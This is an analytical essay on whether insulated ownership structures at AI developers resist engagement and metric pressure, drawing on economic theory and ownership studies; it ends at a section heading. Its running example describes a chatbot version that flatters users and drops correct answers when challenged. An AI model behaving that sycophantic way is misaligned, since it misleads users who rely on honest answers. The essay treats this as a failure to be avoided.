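# Can insulated ownership shield AI developers from competitive pressure to optimize metrics?

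## Insulated ownership and the three kinds of competitive pressure

Insulated ownership is any arrangement that keeps ordinary investors from replacing a company's directors or dictating its goals. Most leading AI developers have some form of it. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, trustees with no financial stake elect most of the board. Founders hold the deciding votes at Meta, at Google's parent company Alphabet, at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and at SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026.

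The foundation and the trust are meant to free a developer from investors' demands so that it can make choices that cost it money. Some of those choices concern catastrophic risks, but many more concern metric optimization, which means steering a product or company by a measurable stand-in, such as daily users, at the expense of what it is supposed to measure. Investors push companies to do this, but so do customers and rivals, and a company can deny its investors control while remaining fully exposed to the other two.

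### One product decision

Suppose a developer runs an A/B test, a trial that gives different users different versions of a product and compares how they respond. People who get the new version of its chatbot come back more often over the next month and rate the answers higher. Then a few employees read the conversations. The new version praises weak business plans and abandons correct answers when users object. Researchers call this sycophancy: a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users rather than tell them what is true or useful. (OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model with this fault in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.)

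Many people inside the company have a reason to ship the new version anyway. The product team has a target for engagement, meaning how often and how long people use the product, and this version meets it. The finance chief is about to raise money and wants to show faster growth. Employees who hold stock gain if that growth raises the company's valuation. Outside the company, investors want growth, and users gave the flattering version higher ratings. Employees who read the conversations, business customers who need accurate answers, and perhaps a regulator or court later on have reasons to oppose it. The chief executive, the directors, and whoever appoints the directors can each refuse to ship it.

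Insulated ownership is in that last position, far from the A/B test. A foundation or trust acts mostly through appointments. It picks directors, who pick a chief executive, who sets the product team's targets. The chain is long even for decisions about dangerous models. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, though a committee of the foundation's board can halt a release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for Anthropic's management to defer to the board on such questions. So for an everyday product choice, insulation would have to work indirectly, by letting a chief executive turn down the flattering version without fearing for their job or the company's funding.

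### Where the pressure comes from

Capital-market pressure comes from those who supply money, and it can affect the chatbot in four ways. Shareholders with votes can replace a board that accepts slower growth, and a chief executive who knows this may pursue faster growth before they try. A falling share price hurts the company even when shareholders have no votes, because new shares then raise less money and employees' stock loses value. Shareholders can also sue, claiming that directors gave away value that belonged to shareholders. Finally, investors can attach terms to new funding or decline to provide it.

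An investor who uses any of these routes probably never hears about sycophancy. Investors see weekly users and revenue, and their demands reach the product team as a target.

Insulating the board from investors protects a developer least against pressure from funding terms. By 2024 Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI without getting a seat, and therefore a vote, on the board of the nonprofit that controlled it. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* reports that late that year several investors supplied $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted into a more conventional business, in which investors could own shares with no cap on their profits. The investors could set this condition without any board votes because OpenAI needed their money.

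Product-market pressure comes from customers' ability to switch to rivals. If users like flattery and a competitor offers it, some of them will switch, and a developer owned entirely by a charity would lose them just as fast as one owned by a hedge fund. The direction of this pressure depends on who pays. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, contrasts xAI, whose plans lean heavily on advertising inside conversations, with Anthropic, which has pledged to keep Claude free of advertising and counts banks, insurers and drugmakers among its biggest clients. Advertisers pay for attention, but an insurer that uses a model to check claims loses money when the model agrees with whoever is typing, so selling to insurers gives a developer a reason to reject the flattering version. Companies that sell to businesses still face pressure to optimize metrics, because business buyers also compare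 models on proxies, such as benchmark scores and demonstrations.

Race pressure is the pressure to match rivals' pace toward more capable AI, and a developer can feel it even with secure funding and no product to sell. Its leaders may believe that whoever builds the most capable systems first will shape what follows, or that a rival would be more careless with them. For the chatbot, race pressure mainly affects the schedule. When a competitor announces a launch, the developer moves its own launch forward and drops the week it had set aside for reading conversations. It then ships the flattering version without anyone preferring it, because nobody has looked closely.

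DeepSeek is the closest thing to a natural test of what race pressure does on its own. For its first three years it took no outside money and was funded by founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer. That gave it slack, meaning money or lead time beyond what a developer needs to stay in competition. In June 2026 it raised its first outside round, of about 51 billion yuan. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported in The Information that DeepSeek sought the money because it was alarmed by a rival's model, Anthropic's Mythos. 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) puts more weight on staff and computing costs. Larger companies were hiring away DeepSeek's researchers, and ten of the nearly 300 people credited on its V4 technical report had already left. Employees held stock options, but without outside investors the options had no market price, which made them a poor counteroffer to cash.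 DeepSeek was also planning its own data centers, on a scale that High-Flyer could hardly have funded alone.

These accounts differ on what triggered DeepSeek's search for outside capital, but in both the pressure came from rivals, not from outside shareholders, because DeepSeek had none. A developer that avoids investor pressure by not needing outside money stays free of it only as long as it can afford to keep up with its rivals.

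### Forms of insulation and the routes they close

Under nonprofit control, a charity appoints the directors of a business that may have many other shareholders. Those shareholders cannot use their votes to choose the board, whatever fraction of the shares the charity owns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its foundation kept the full right to appoint directors and received 26% of the new company, while Microsoft received 27%. Ebrahim concludes from these percentages that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control, but they measure claims on the company's value, not control over its board. The smaller stake does make the company more dependent on other investors, because they now own most of the capital and the company will want more from them.

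A purpose trust gives the same kind of power to trustees who serve a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust votes through a special class of stock that carries no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trustees therefore gain nothing when the share price rises, which removes a personal motive as well as an outside threat. Managers and employees who hold ordinary shares still have that motive.

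In a foundation-owned firm, the controlling owner is a foundation with no owners of its own. The Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk is the best-known case. Ebrahim gives a smaller example, The Philadelphia Inquirer, a newspaper company owned by the nonprofit Lenfest Institute. A foundation that holds a controlling share of votes can block both takeovers and shareholder revolts. If the firm also pays for its growth out of profits, funding terms no longer matter much. Funding growth from profits is hard for an AI developer, because computing costs have far exceeded what a young company earns.

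Founders usually insulate themselves through dual-class shares, whose unequal votes let them control a company with a minority of the capital. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one class with one vote per share and another with ten, whose holders also elect a majority of the board. Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Musk held 85% of the votes shortly before the company went public. Such structures are not unusual. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

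Dual-class shares prevent outside shareholders from outvoting the founder and keep out hostile bidders, but the founder's own wealth still depends on the share price. They also don't limit the founder's goals, so a founder who wants more daily users can pursue them with less interference than an ordinary chief executive. Trustees at least have a written purpose that others can judge them against.

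A private company has no daily share price or public shareholders, but it has to deal with a few large investors who can bargain hard, unless it is in such demand that it can set the terms. DeepSeek was in that position. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, investors in its first round had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year lock-up. China's state-backed AI fund was the one exception and kept its voting rights. Liang told investors beforehand that research would come before short-term profit. A similar second round, of at least 100 billion yuan, followed in the autumn. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reports that its 31 outside investors entered through another partnership, again managed by a company that Liang owns almost entirely. DeepSeek is now preparing to list its shares in Shanghai,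 so it may soon have a daily share price.

All of these arrangements act on capital-market pressure. None of them stops a user from switching chatbots or a rival from training a better model. At most, they let a company bear the resulting loss if it has a source of funding.

### What a public benefit corporation's directors must do

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group, are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, created this type of company in 2013. No court there ruled directly on PBC directors' duties until July 29, 2026, as Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco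 note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*.

The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, did not involve AI. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) describes how MPower Financing, a PBC that finances international students, ran short of cash in early 2025. Two investment funds, existing lenders that owned about a quarter of its stock, agreed to lend roughly $28 million more. In return, they could convert their debt into shares, which would raise their stake to nearly 85% and cut everyone else's from 74.5% to 15%. A committee of three independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for better offers and approved the deal without a shareholder vote. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee should have searched harder for a better price.

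That argument is strong for an ordinary Delaware corporation. Since the *Revlon* ruling of 1986, directors who sell control of a company have had to seek the best price reasonably available. Directors of ordinary corporations also have a general duty to maximize the company's long-term value for stockholders, and may consider other groups only as a means to that end. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) quotes the court's statement of this duty, whose wording comes partly from a 2024 case against Meta's directors.

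Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty to get the best price, because it would contradict their duty to balance three sets of interests. Cook then dismissed the suit under a safe harbor in the PBC statute, under which directors satisfy their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Cook read that phrase as excluding only waste, where the company gets essentially nothing in return. The stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested. They had attacked its search for a better price, but hadn't shown that it failed to inform itself about the other two interests. Cook left open whether courts might review a PBC's sale of control more strictly in future, by asking if the directors' balance fell within a range of reasonableness.

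Under this ruling, a PBC board that studies the lost revenue, the effect on users and the company's purpose, and then rejects the flattering version of the chatbot, has little to fear from a shareholder lawsuit. A board that studies the same material and ships that version seems just as safe, because the safe harbor protects a careful decision either way. In *Drakes Landing* itself, it protected directors who had given creditors a path to control. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) writes that, under the holding, PBC directors "can and must balance" the three interests. Directors who never considered users would have a weaker defense, but the board decides how much weight to give users' interests.

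Users couldn't enforce the duty anyway. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to serve. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the company or, if its shares trade on a national exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. OpenAI is private, so its shareholders would need the full 2%. 大和総研 (2026), the Daiwa Institute of Research, puts the company's valuation after its March 2026 funding round at about $852 billion, which makes a 2% stake worth about $17 billion.

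PBC status therefore reduces the pressure from lawsuits, but only modestly for routine product decisions. The directors of an ordinary company could also reject the flattering version by arguing that users who trust a chatbot are worth more in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess that kind of judgment. PBC status matters more when honesty plainly costs money and directors can't make that argument, or when someone offers to buy the company.

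### Who controls the leading developers

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Developer | Who controls it | Main sources of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes the directors | ChatGPT subscriptions; fees for access to its models |
| Anthropic | A trust that elects four of seven directors; co-founders with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters | Sales to businesses |
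| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes through ten-vote shares | Alphabet's advertising and cloud computing |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through ten-vote shares | Advertising |
| SpaceX's AI division | Elon Musk, through ten-vote shares | Leasing computing capacity; the chatbot Grok; the social network X |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, with about 67% of the shares and control of the outside investors' partnerships | Fees for access to its models |

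Alphabet and Meta can pay for much of their AI work with advertising revenue, so their founders face little pressure from funding terms, but that revenue depends on engagement. By contrast, DeepSeek had revenue of about 475 million yuan and a net loss of about 715 million from January to July 2026, according to 动察Beating, so it still needs capital from investors who have almost no votes.

SpaceX's AI business fits Gadinis's picture of an advertising business less well than one might expect. The AI division took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times the previous quarter's figure. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, lists among the sources computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google, rivals that use it to compete. Gerut gives no breakdown, so it is unclear how much of the division's income depends on keeping people talking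 to Grok.

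## What economic theory predicts

Economists have models of all three pressures, but most describe ordinary companies, schools or hospitals and need some adapting to apply to chatbots. The models are useful mainly because they show which assumptions must hold for a change of owner to change what a company does.

### Why clever investors still cause trouble

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that capital-market pressure can do harm even when investors know that companies inflate their numbers and discount the numbers accordingly, because managers still have a reason to inflate them.

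In the model, investors see a company's earnings each year and use them to forecast later ones. Managers can raise this year's earnings by borrowing from next year's, for instance by spending less on looking after clients, and investors cannot see them do it. The first dollar costs the company only its normal rate of return, but each further dollar costs more, so the company is worth most when managers borrow nothing. However, managers also care about today's share price. Stein gives this concern a weight, π, which can stand for the chance of a takeover or for the company's need to sell new shares. A second number, α, measures how much investors raise their forecast of future earnings when this year's go up by a dollar. If r is the discount rate, managers keep borrowing until one more dollar today costs

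(1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πα / r)

dollars next year. When π is zero this comes to 1 + r, and managers do what is best for the company. With r and π both at 10% and α at one half, it comes to about $1.83, so managers will give up $1.83 next year to show one extra dollar now.

Investors can work out that managers pad earnings, and they subtract the expected padding from whatever the company reports. Managers still pad, because investors would mark down honest earnings too, and a manager who stopped would only lower the share price. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Managers and investors would both prefer honest numbers that investors believe, but once investors believed the numbers, managers would have a reason to inflate them.

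Stein points out that start-ups feel less pressure over earnings, because investors learn little from this year's earnings about a firm whose main product doesn't exist yet. But investors can judge an AI developer by its weekly users instead, and a chatbot that flatters people can raise that number now at the expense of later use. People come back more often this quarter, but some of them leave later, when the advice turns out to be bad.

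Insulated ownership solves only part of this problem. Control over the votes removes the threat of a takeover but not the need to sell new shares. Stein treats financial slack as a separate protection, similar to a takeover defense, because a company that can pay for its own investments doesn't have to impress outside investors. A developer with a trustee-elected board and frequent funding rounds is protected from takeovers but lacks financial slack.

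Stein argued against the finance economist Michael Jensen, who saw capital-market pressure as useful discipline for managers who would otherwise run companies to suit themselves. Stein accepts that managers' freedom can do harm as well as good. Because investors can't see everything managers do, pressure from investors leads managers to cut good spending along with bad, and relieving that pressure protects both.

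### Targets inside the company

Investors' demands usually reach employees as targets and bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents feared they would neglect curiosity and writing to drill whatever the test covered. In the model, the opponents can be right even when the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money, because spending more time on tested material leaves less for everything else.

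Their starkest result concerns a building contractor. Finishing on time is easy to measure, but care and good advice are not. If the job is worthless to the homeowner without some care, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for speed. Any such bonus makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the contractor than an hour spent on care, so care falls to zero. Without a bonus, the contractor is indifferent between the two and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. This result depends on people willingly doing some work without extra pay, and on the two tasks competing for the contractor's effort. When work on one makes the other easier, a bonus can help both.

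Honest answers are like the contractor's care, and engagement is like speed. An owner who doesn't need fast growth can abolish the engagement bonus, which is probably the most direct way for insulated ownership to affect an A/B test. But if a foundation appoints directors who leave the bonus in place, the product team has the same reason to ship the flattering version as it would under a hedge fund. Stock options also reward engagement if the share price follows user growth.

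Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks in another with weak incentives. At an AI company, the people who read conversations would then work on fixed pay, separately from the people with the growth target. The model does not cover which team prevails when they disagree about a launch.

### Promises that customers can believe

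Customers also have trouble measuring quality. When a chatbot praises a business plan, the user can't easily tell whether the plan deserves it, and could hardly prove in court that it didn't. In 1980 the law scholar Henry Hansmann proposed that nonprofits exist because of this kind of "contract failure." A nonprofit cannot distribute profits to the people who control it, so they have less to gain from cheating customers. *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turned this idea into a simple model.

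In a simple model, an entrepreneur is paid for a product before deciding how good to make it. Lower quality saves money, but each unit of quality withheld hurts the entrepreneur as much as losing b dollars, through a bad conscience or a damaged reputation. A for-profit owner keeps every dollar saved, so they raise quality only until the next unit would cost b dollars. The head of a nonprofit has to spend the savings on perks, such as better offices and longer vacations. If a dollar of perks is worth only d dollars to that person, with d below 1, they raise quality until the next unit would cost b/d dollars. If the cost of quality is proportional to the square of quality and d is one half, the nonprofit's product is twice as good. Customers expect this and pay more for it, so even a selfish entrepreneur may prefer to run a nonprofit.

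The promise is worthless if the entrepreneur can collect the higher price, convert the company to a for-profit and keep the profits. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law restricted such conversions well enough to make the promise credible. They also predicted that very profitable firms would rarely be nonprofits, because a ban on taking profits would cost their founders the most. AI developers hope for enormous profits, and OpenAI has already restructured so that investors can own ordinary shares.

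The economic model also fits Anthropic poorly because it assumes that whoever chooses quality can't take the profits. That restriction covers Anthropic's trustees but not the people who tune its AI models, so the economic model's main mechanism, a weaker incentive for whoever decides on quality, doesn't apply to the product team.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), in the American Business Law Journal, rejects the theory more broadly. It finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and argues that comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would personally gain from cheating is the wrong test. Glaeser and Shleifer had already noticed that some studies found no difference in quality between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. They suggested that quality too vague to write into a contract may also be too vague for researchers to measure. This is plausible, but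 it makes their theory hard to refute.

### When rivals cut corners

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, assumes that business owners value ethical conduct and will give up more income for it when they are richer. If a competitor cuts its costs by doing something objectionable, such as hiring children, prices fall across the market. This lowers the income of more ethical owners, who then become less willing to sacrifice money for ethical conduct. The bad practice can therefore spread without anyone becoming greedier. In a market with no spare profit, an owner who refuses to adopt the practice goes bankrupt.

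The paper's examples include American universities, which have no shareholders. They still went into commercial sports, research and online courses, because they compete for professors and students and the extra money helped them do it. Universities with large endowments could resist longer. In Shleifer's words, "The richer the competitor, the more it will pay for being ethical." But even for the richest, Shleifer expected persuasion to delay commercialization at best. He is more optimistic about the long run, since competition makes societies richer and richer societies demand better conduct, but that is little help to a developer facing immediate competition.

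*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) disputes the idea that fiercer competition generally makes companies behave worse. Competition makes customers quicker to leave, so a company loses more of them by behaving well. But it also lowers prices, so the company loses less profit on each one. The two effects cancel exactly if owners care about harm in proportion to sales, the cost of behaving well also rises in proportion to sales, and prices can move freely.

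The model's assumption about prices is the doubtful one for chatbots. A company that can't lower its price has to compete through the product, and if customers like something harmful, the company will give them more of it. Many people use chatbots for free, and a price of zero can hardly go lower. Flattery also fits the kind of harm in the model, because customers may enjoy it now and regret it later, or never learn that the answer was wrong.

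Prices also stop moving when a company has cut them to cost and still has to break even. Dewatripont and Tirole find that nonprofits and unusually ethical companies are the ones that reach this point. These firms still behave at least as well as their rivals, but under intense competition they start to imitate those rivals. Dewatripont and Tirole propose sheltering them from for-profit competitors, which a developer's charter cannot do.

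### A race with no investors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, without including investors or customers. Each team has a random level of capability between zero and a fixed maximum, and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

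A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 minus its "enmity" if another team does, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins as long as there is no disaster, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning, but makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. When no team knows any capability, including its own, these effects balance at

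safety = maximum capability / (enmity × number of teams)

or at full safety if the result is above 1. They derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
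| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity between them, and more knowledge of their capabilities. When every team's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. It therefore takes less care when a rival is close behind. Teams that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, can't tell when the race is close, so they can't reduce safety in response.

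There are exceptions. When capability matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race slightly safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When both enmity and the maximum capability are low, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

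The model does not include owners, so insulation could matter only by changing a team's enmity. Insulation might lower enmity, because an owner who cares about humanity as a whole should welcome a rival's safe success. If every team had zero enmity, all of them would choose full safety. But people who start a lab because they distrust the existing ones may have more enmity than an ordinary investor, who can own shares in competing labs. Because all teams in it have the same enmity, the model cannot show what one team with low enmity would do among hostile ones.

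### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A lab can tune its products for engagement at any level e from 0 to 1. It earns A + 10e billion dollars a year and needs K billion to stay at the frontier. Its owner is completely insulated from investors and wants only to limit the harm from engagement, so the owner chooses the lowest e at which the lab earns at least K billion. An owner who wanted to maximize profit would choose e = 1 whatever the values of A and K.

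| Situation | A | K | Unconditional funding | Level of e the owner chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little competition | 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Price competition | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Price competition and a race | 6 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, with a donor | 6 | 16 | 4 | 0.6 |

At first the lab has $2 billion more than it needs, so the owner can choose how much to tune the model for metrics. Price competition uses up that surplus. Once the race raises the cost of staying at the frontier to $16 billion, the owner does exactly what a profit-maximizer would do, even though no investor has any power over the lab. If the cost rose to $17 billion, no amount of tuning would bring in enough revenue to cover it, and the lab would have to find outside money or fall behind.

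The donor's $4 billion lowers e from 1 to 0.6 because it comes without conditions. If the donor required e to stay at 0.9 or higher, e would fall only to 0.9, and three-quarters of the reduction would be lost. Glaeser and Shleifer reach a similar result with a different model, in which unrestricted donations raise quality at a nonprofit because its head already has plenty of perks and cares less about the next dollar. The same gift to a for-profit firm has no effect on quality, since its owner still wants every dollar.

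So insulated ownership protects users only where there is slack. We can't determine from theory how much slack a real lab has, which depends on the lab's costs, its funding and the value of engagement. If fully tuning for engagement brought in $1 billion instead of $10 billion, it wouldn't cover a $4 billion shortfall, and this owner would have no reason to do it.

K also depends partly on the judgment of a lab's leaders that it has to be at the frontier. An owner willing to stay a year behind might need far less money. Some of what looks like outside pressure therefore comes from a belief held inside the lab, which an insulated owner could in principle reject.

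The example also lets the owner observe e and set it directly, whereas a real trustee may never see the A/B test. Outside researchers also have trouble observing such choices. Stein warns that managers are most likely to cut spending that doesn't show up clearly in a company's accounts, so a study that relies on those accounts can easily miss the cuts.

### What owners do with their freedom

When A is 12 and K is 10, the owner could choose any e from 0 to 1 and still cover costs. The owner chose 0 only because of the assumption about what this owner wants. A founder with ten-vote shares who wants the largest possible audience would choose 1, and ordinary shareholders couldn't stop it. A foundation might choose 1 for charitable reasons. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, has more to spend on good causes when its stake in the company is worth more.

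Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, writes that the managers of nonprofits, which have no owners, have autonomy "almost unparalleled in the economy." They face no takeovers, often choose their own successors on the board, and have missions too vague to enforce easily. Some nonprofits reflect the quirks of their chief executive, but more often they come to serve their most prestigious employees as they grow richer. American hospitals, for example, began as charities for the poor under their donors' control, and many became research centers that suited their leading doctors. Professors gained similar influence over universities.

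At an AI lab, the equivalent group would be its top researchers, who have even more leverage because rivals are trying to hire them. They may care a great deal about honest models, but they may also want the biggest computing budget and the chance to be first, in which case freedom from investors would intensify competition between labs.

Glaeser's model also predicts that nonprofits become more commercial when their income falls, which agrees with the worked example. But Glaeser views competition much more favorably than Shleifer does. Glaeser is puzzled that most hospitals and universities do their jobs reasonably well when their managers have so little supervision, and thinks this is probably because they have to compete for customers and donors.

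Both views can be right, because they make different assumptions about what customers want. Suppose customers pay for restraint, so that the lab earns A + 10(1 − e). Every owner who cares about money then chooses e = 0, and having a harm-limiting owner makes no further difference. Dewatripont and Tirole find the same reversal when prices are fixed: more competition lowers standards if customers prefer the harmful version and raises them if customers prefer the better one.

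In such a market, insulation can do harm. If A is 12 and K is 10, an owner who likes engagement for its own sake can set e at 1, forgo $10 billion in revenue and still cover all costs. An owner who had to answer to investors would have trouble justifying that. Insurers that use a model to check claims are customers of this kind, while many people who chat with the same model may prefer the flattering version. For a developer that serves both, the direction of product-market pressure depends on which group brings in more revenue.

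## Statistical studies of ownership in other industries

There are too few AI developers to test these ownership models statistically, but economists have compared thousands of companies and hospitals with different kinds of owners. Studies of Danish foundations, private companies and founder-controlled companies help show whether a business behaves differently when ordinary investors can't put pressure on it. Studies of American hospitals help show whether such a difference survives competition from for-profit rivals.

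### Danish companies owned by foundations

Foundation-owned firms are rare in the United States because the law imposes heavy fines on foundations that hold a controlling stake in a business. In Denmark, foundations control about 1,600 businesses. A Danish industrial foundation is a nonprofit whose main purpose is to preserve a company. The founder gives the foundation the company's shares and can't take them back. When the founder dies, the shares stay with the foundation instead of passing to heirs who might fight over the company.

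*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 of these businesses from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other Danish companies.

| Measure | Foundation-owned firms | Other firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owners' equity as a share of total assets | 52% | 42% |
| Score on an index of long-term behavior, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Estimated chance of surviving past age 40 | 30% | 10% |
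| Share of firms alive at age 30 that are gone by 60 | 30% | 80% |

The foundation-owned firms were much larger, averaging 817 employees compared with 38, so Thomsen and colleagues also adjusted for size, industry and profits. After these adjustments, the foundation-owned firms' equity was still 11 percentage points higher than that of all other firms and 6 points higher than that of family-owned ones. Because foundation-owned firms borrow less, they can survive a bad year more easily.

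The index comes closer to measuring what managers do day to day. It combines nine items, including whether a company reports any research spending, how fast its assets grow, how much cash it holds and whether it cuts staff. Foundation-owned firms scored only slightly higher, mainly because of how they financed themselves. They treated employees about the same as other firms did. On investment they scored no better than family firms, and among companies with at least 100 employees they scored worse than the rest. Foundation ownership mostly makes companies careful with money. There is little sign here that it makes them spend more on the future, though the investment result is uncertain because many unlisted companies don't report their research spending.

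The survival figures look more impressive, but some of the gap comes from the way foundations acquire companies. A founder typically hands over the shares about 30 years after starting the business. Companies that failed before then never became foundation-owned, so they count as failures in the other group. Comparing only companies that reached age 30 removes this problem, and the gap is still large.

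It doesn't remove the more general selection objection that patient founders choose ownership structures that allow patience. A founder who gives a company to a foundation has probably run it cautiously for decades, and has a healthy company to give. Thomsen and colleagues think some selection of this kind is very likely. They couldn't rule it out because they had no event that pushed companies into foundation ownership for reasons unrelated to their patience. They also didn't test whether patience made the companies more profitable. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) later disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped to pay for the research project.

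Selection makes it just as hard to tell from AI developers' behavior so far whether ownership structure affects what they do. If a lab whose founders chose a trust or a nonprofit turns down a profitable but harmful product, the founders might have turned it down under any structure. The lab's behavior after the founders leave or change their minds would be clearer evidence of the structure's effect.

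### Private and listed companies in the United States

Stein's model predicts that managers who worry about the share price will cut worthwhile spending to make current earnings look better. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) tested this by comparing listed companies with private ones, whose owners mostly run the business themselves. Private American companies rarely publish accounts, but the firm Sageworks collects them from accountants and removes the names. Asker and colleagues paired each listed company with a private one of similar size in the same industry, giving 11,372 yearly observations of each kind between 2002 and 2011.

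The private companies added new buildings and equipment worth an average of 6.8% of their total assets each year, compared with 3.7% for the listed companies. Private companies also responded more strongly to new opportunities. When sales growth rose by 10 percentage points, a private company increased its investment by about 1.2% of assets and a listed company by about 0.3%. Private companies invested more when their state cut corporate taxes, while listed companies barely responded.

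Listed companies might also invest less because their managers prefer a quiet life or because regulation slows them down. To separate these explanations from Stein's, Asker and colleagues estimated how strongly share prices in each industry react to earnings news, which corresponds to α in Stein's model. In industries where share prices don't react to earnings, managers gain nothing by inflating earnings, and listed companies there responded to investment opportunities about as strongly as private ones. The more share prices reacted to earnings, the less listed companies responded, while private companies responded the same way in every industry. A preference for a quiet life wouldn't produce this pattern.

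Selection could still explain part of the result, since companies choose whether to list. Asker and colleagues therefore studied 90 companies that went public between 1990 and 2007 only to let existing owners sell shares, not to raise money for the business. After listing, these companies invested less and responded less to opportunities than before. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence than a comparison of different companies, although the owners still chose when to sell.

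They also used the supply of venture capital in a company's home state two years after its founding, because start-ups with venture funding are more likely to list later. Companies that listed for this reason also seemed to invest less, by 3.8% of assets a year. That estimate is imprecise, and it depends on the assumption that venture capital decades ago affects a company's investment today only by making the company more likely to list.

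The results don't extend to the largest tenth of listed companies, where Alphabet and Meta belong. That tenth responded to opportunities even more strongly than the private companies in the sample. Sageworks also doesn't record research spending, which is a serious omission when studying technology companies.

In *Investment differences between public and private firms*, Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021) filled that gap with American tax returns, which cover research as well as equipment and represent all corporations. They found that listed and private companies invest similar amounts in physical capital, contrary to Asker and colleagues, and that listed companies spend about 50% more on research relative to their assets than similar private ones. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2018), also found that companies shifted their investment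 toward research after going public and away from it after going private.

The two teams disagree about the total effect of a listing but agree that pressure over earnings does harm. In the tax data, listed companies' lead in research shrank when shareholders pressed harder for earnings, though it didn't disappear. A listing brings both pressure and money, and the money seems to matter more for research. An AI developer's largest expense is the computing needed to develop and run its models, so it has a lot to lose by avoiding investors altogether.

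The private companies in these studies also differ from OpenAI in their ownership. Asker and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve survey in which 94% of larger private companies had fewer than ten shareholders, and the controlling shareholder managed 83% of them. These companies can ignore outside investors because they have very few, whereas a private AI developer that has raised tens of billions of dollars from outsiders has many to satisfy.

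### Founders with extra votes

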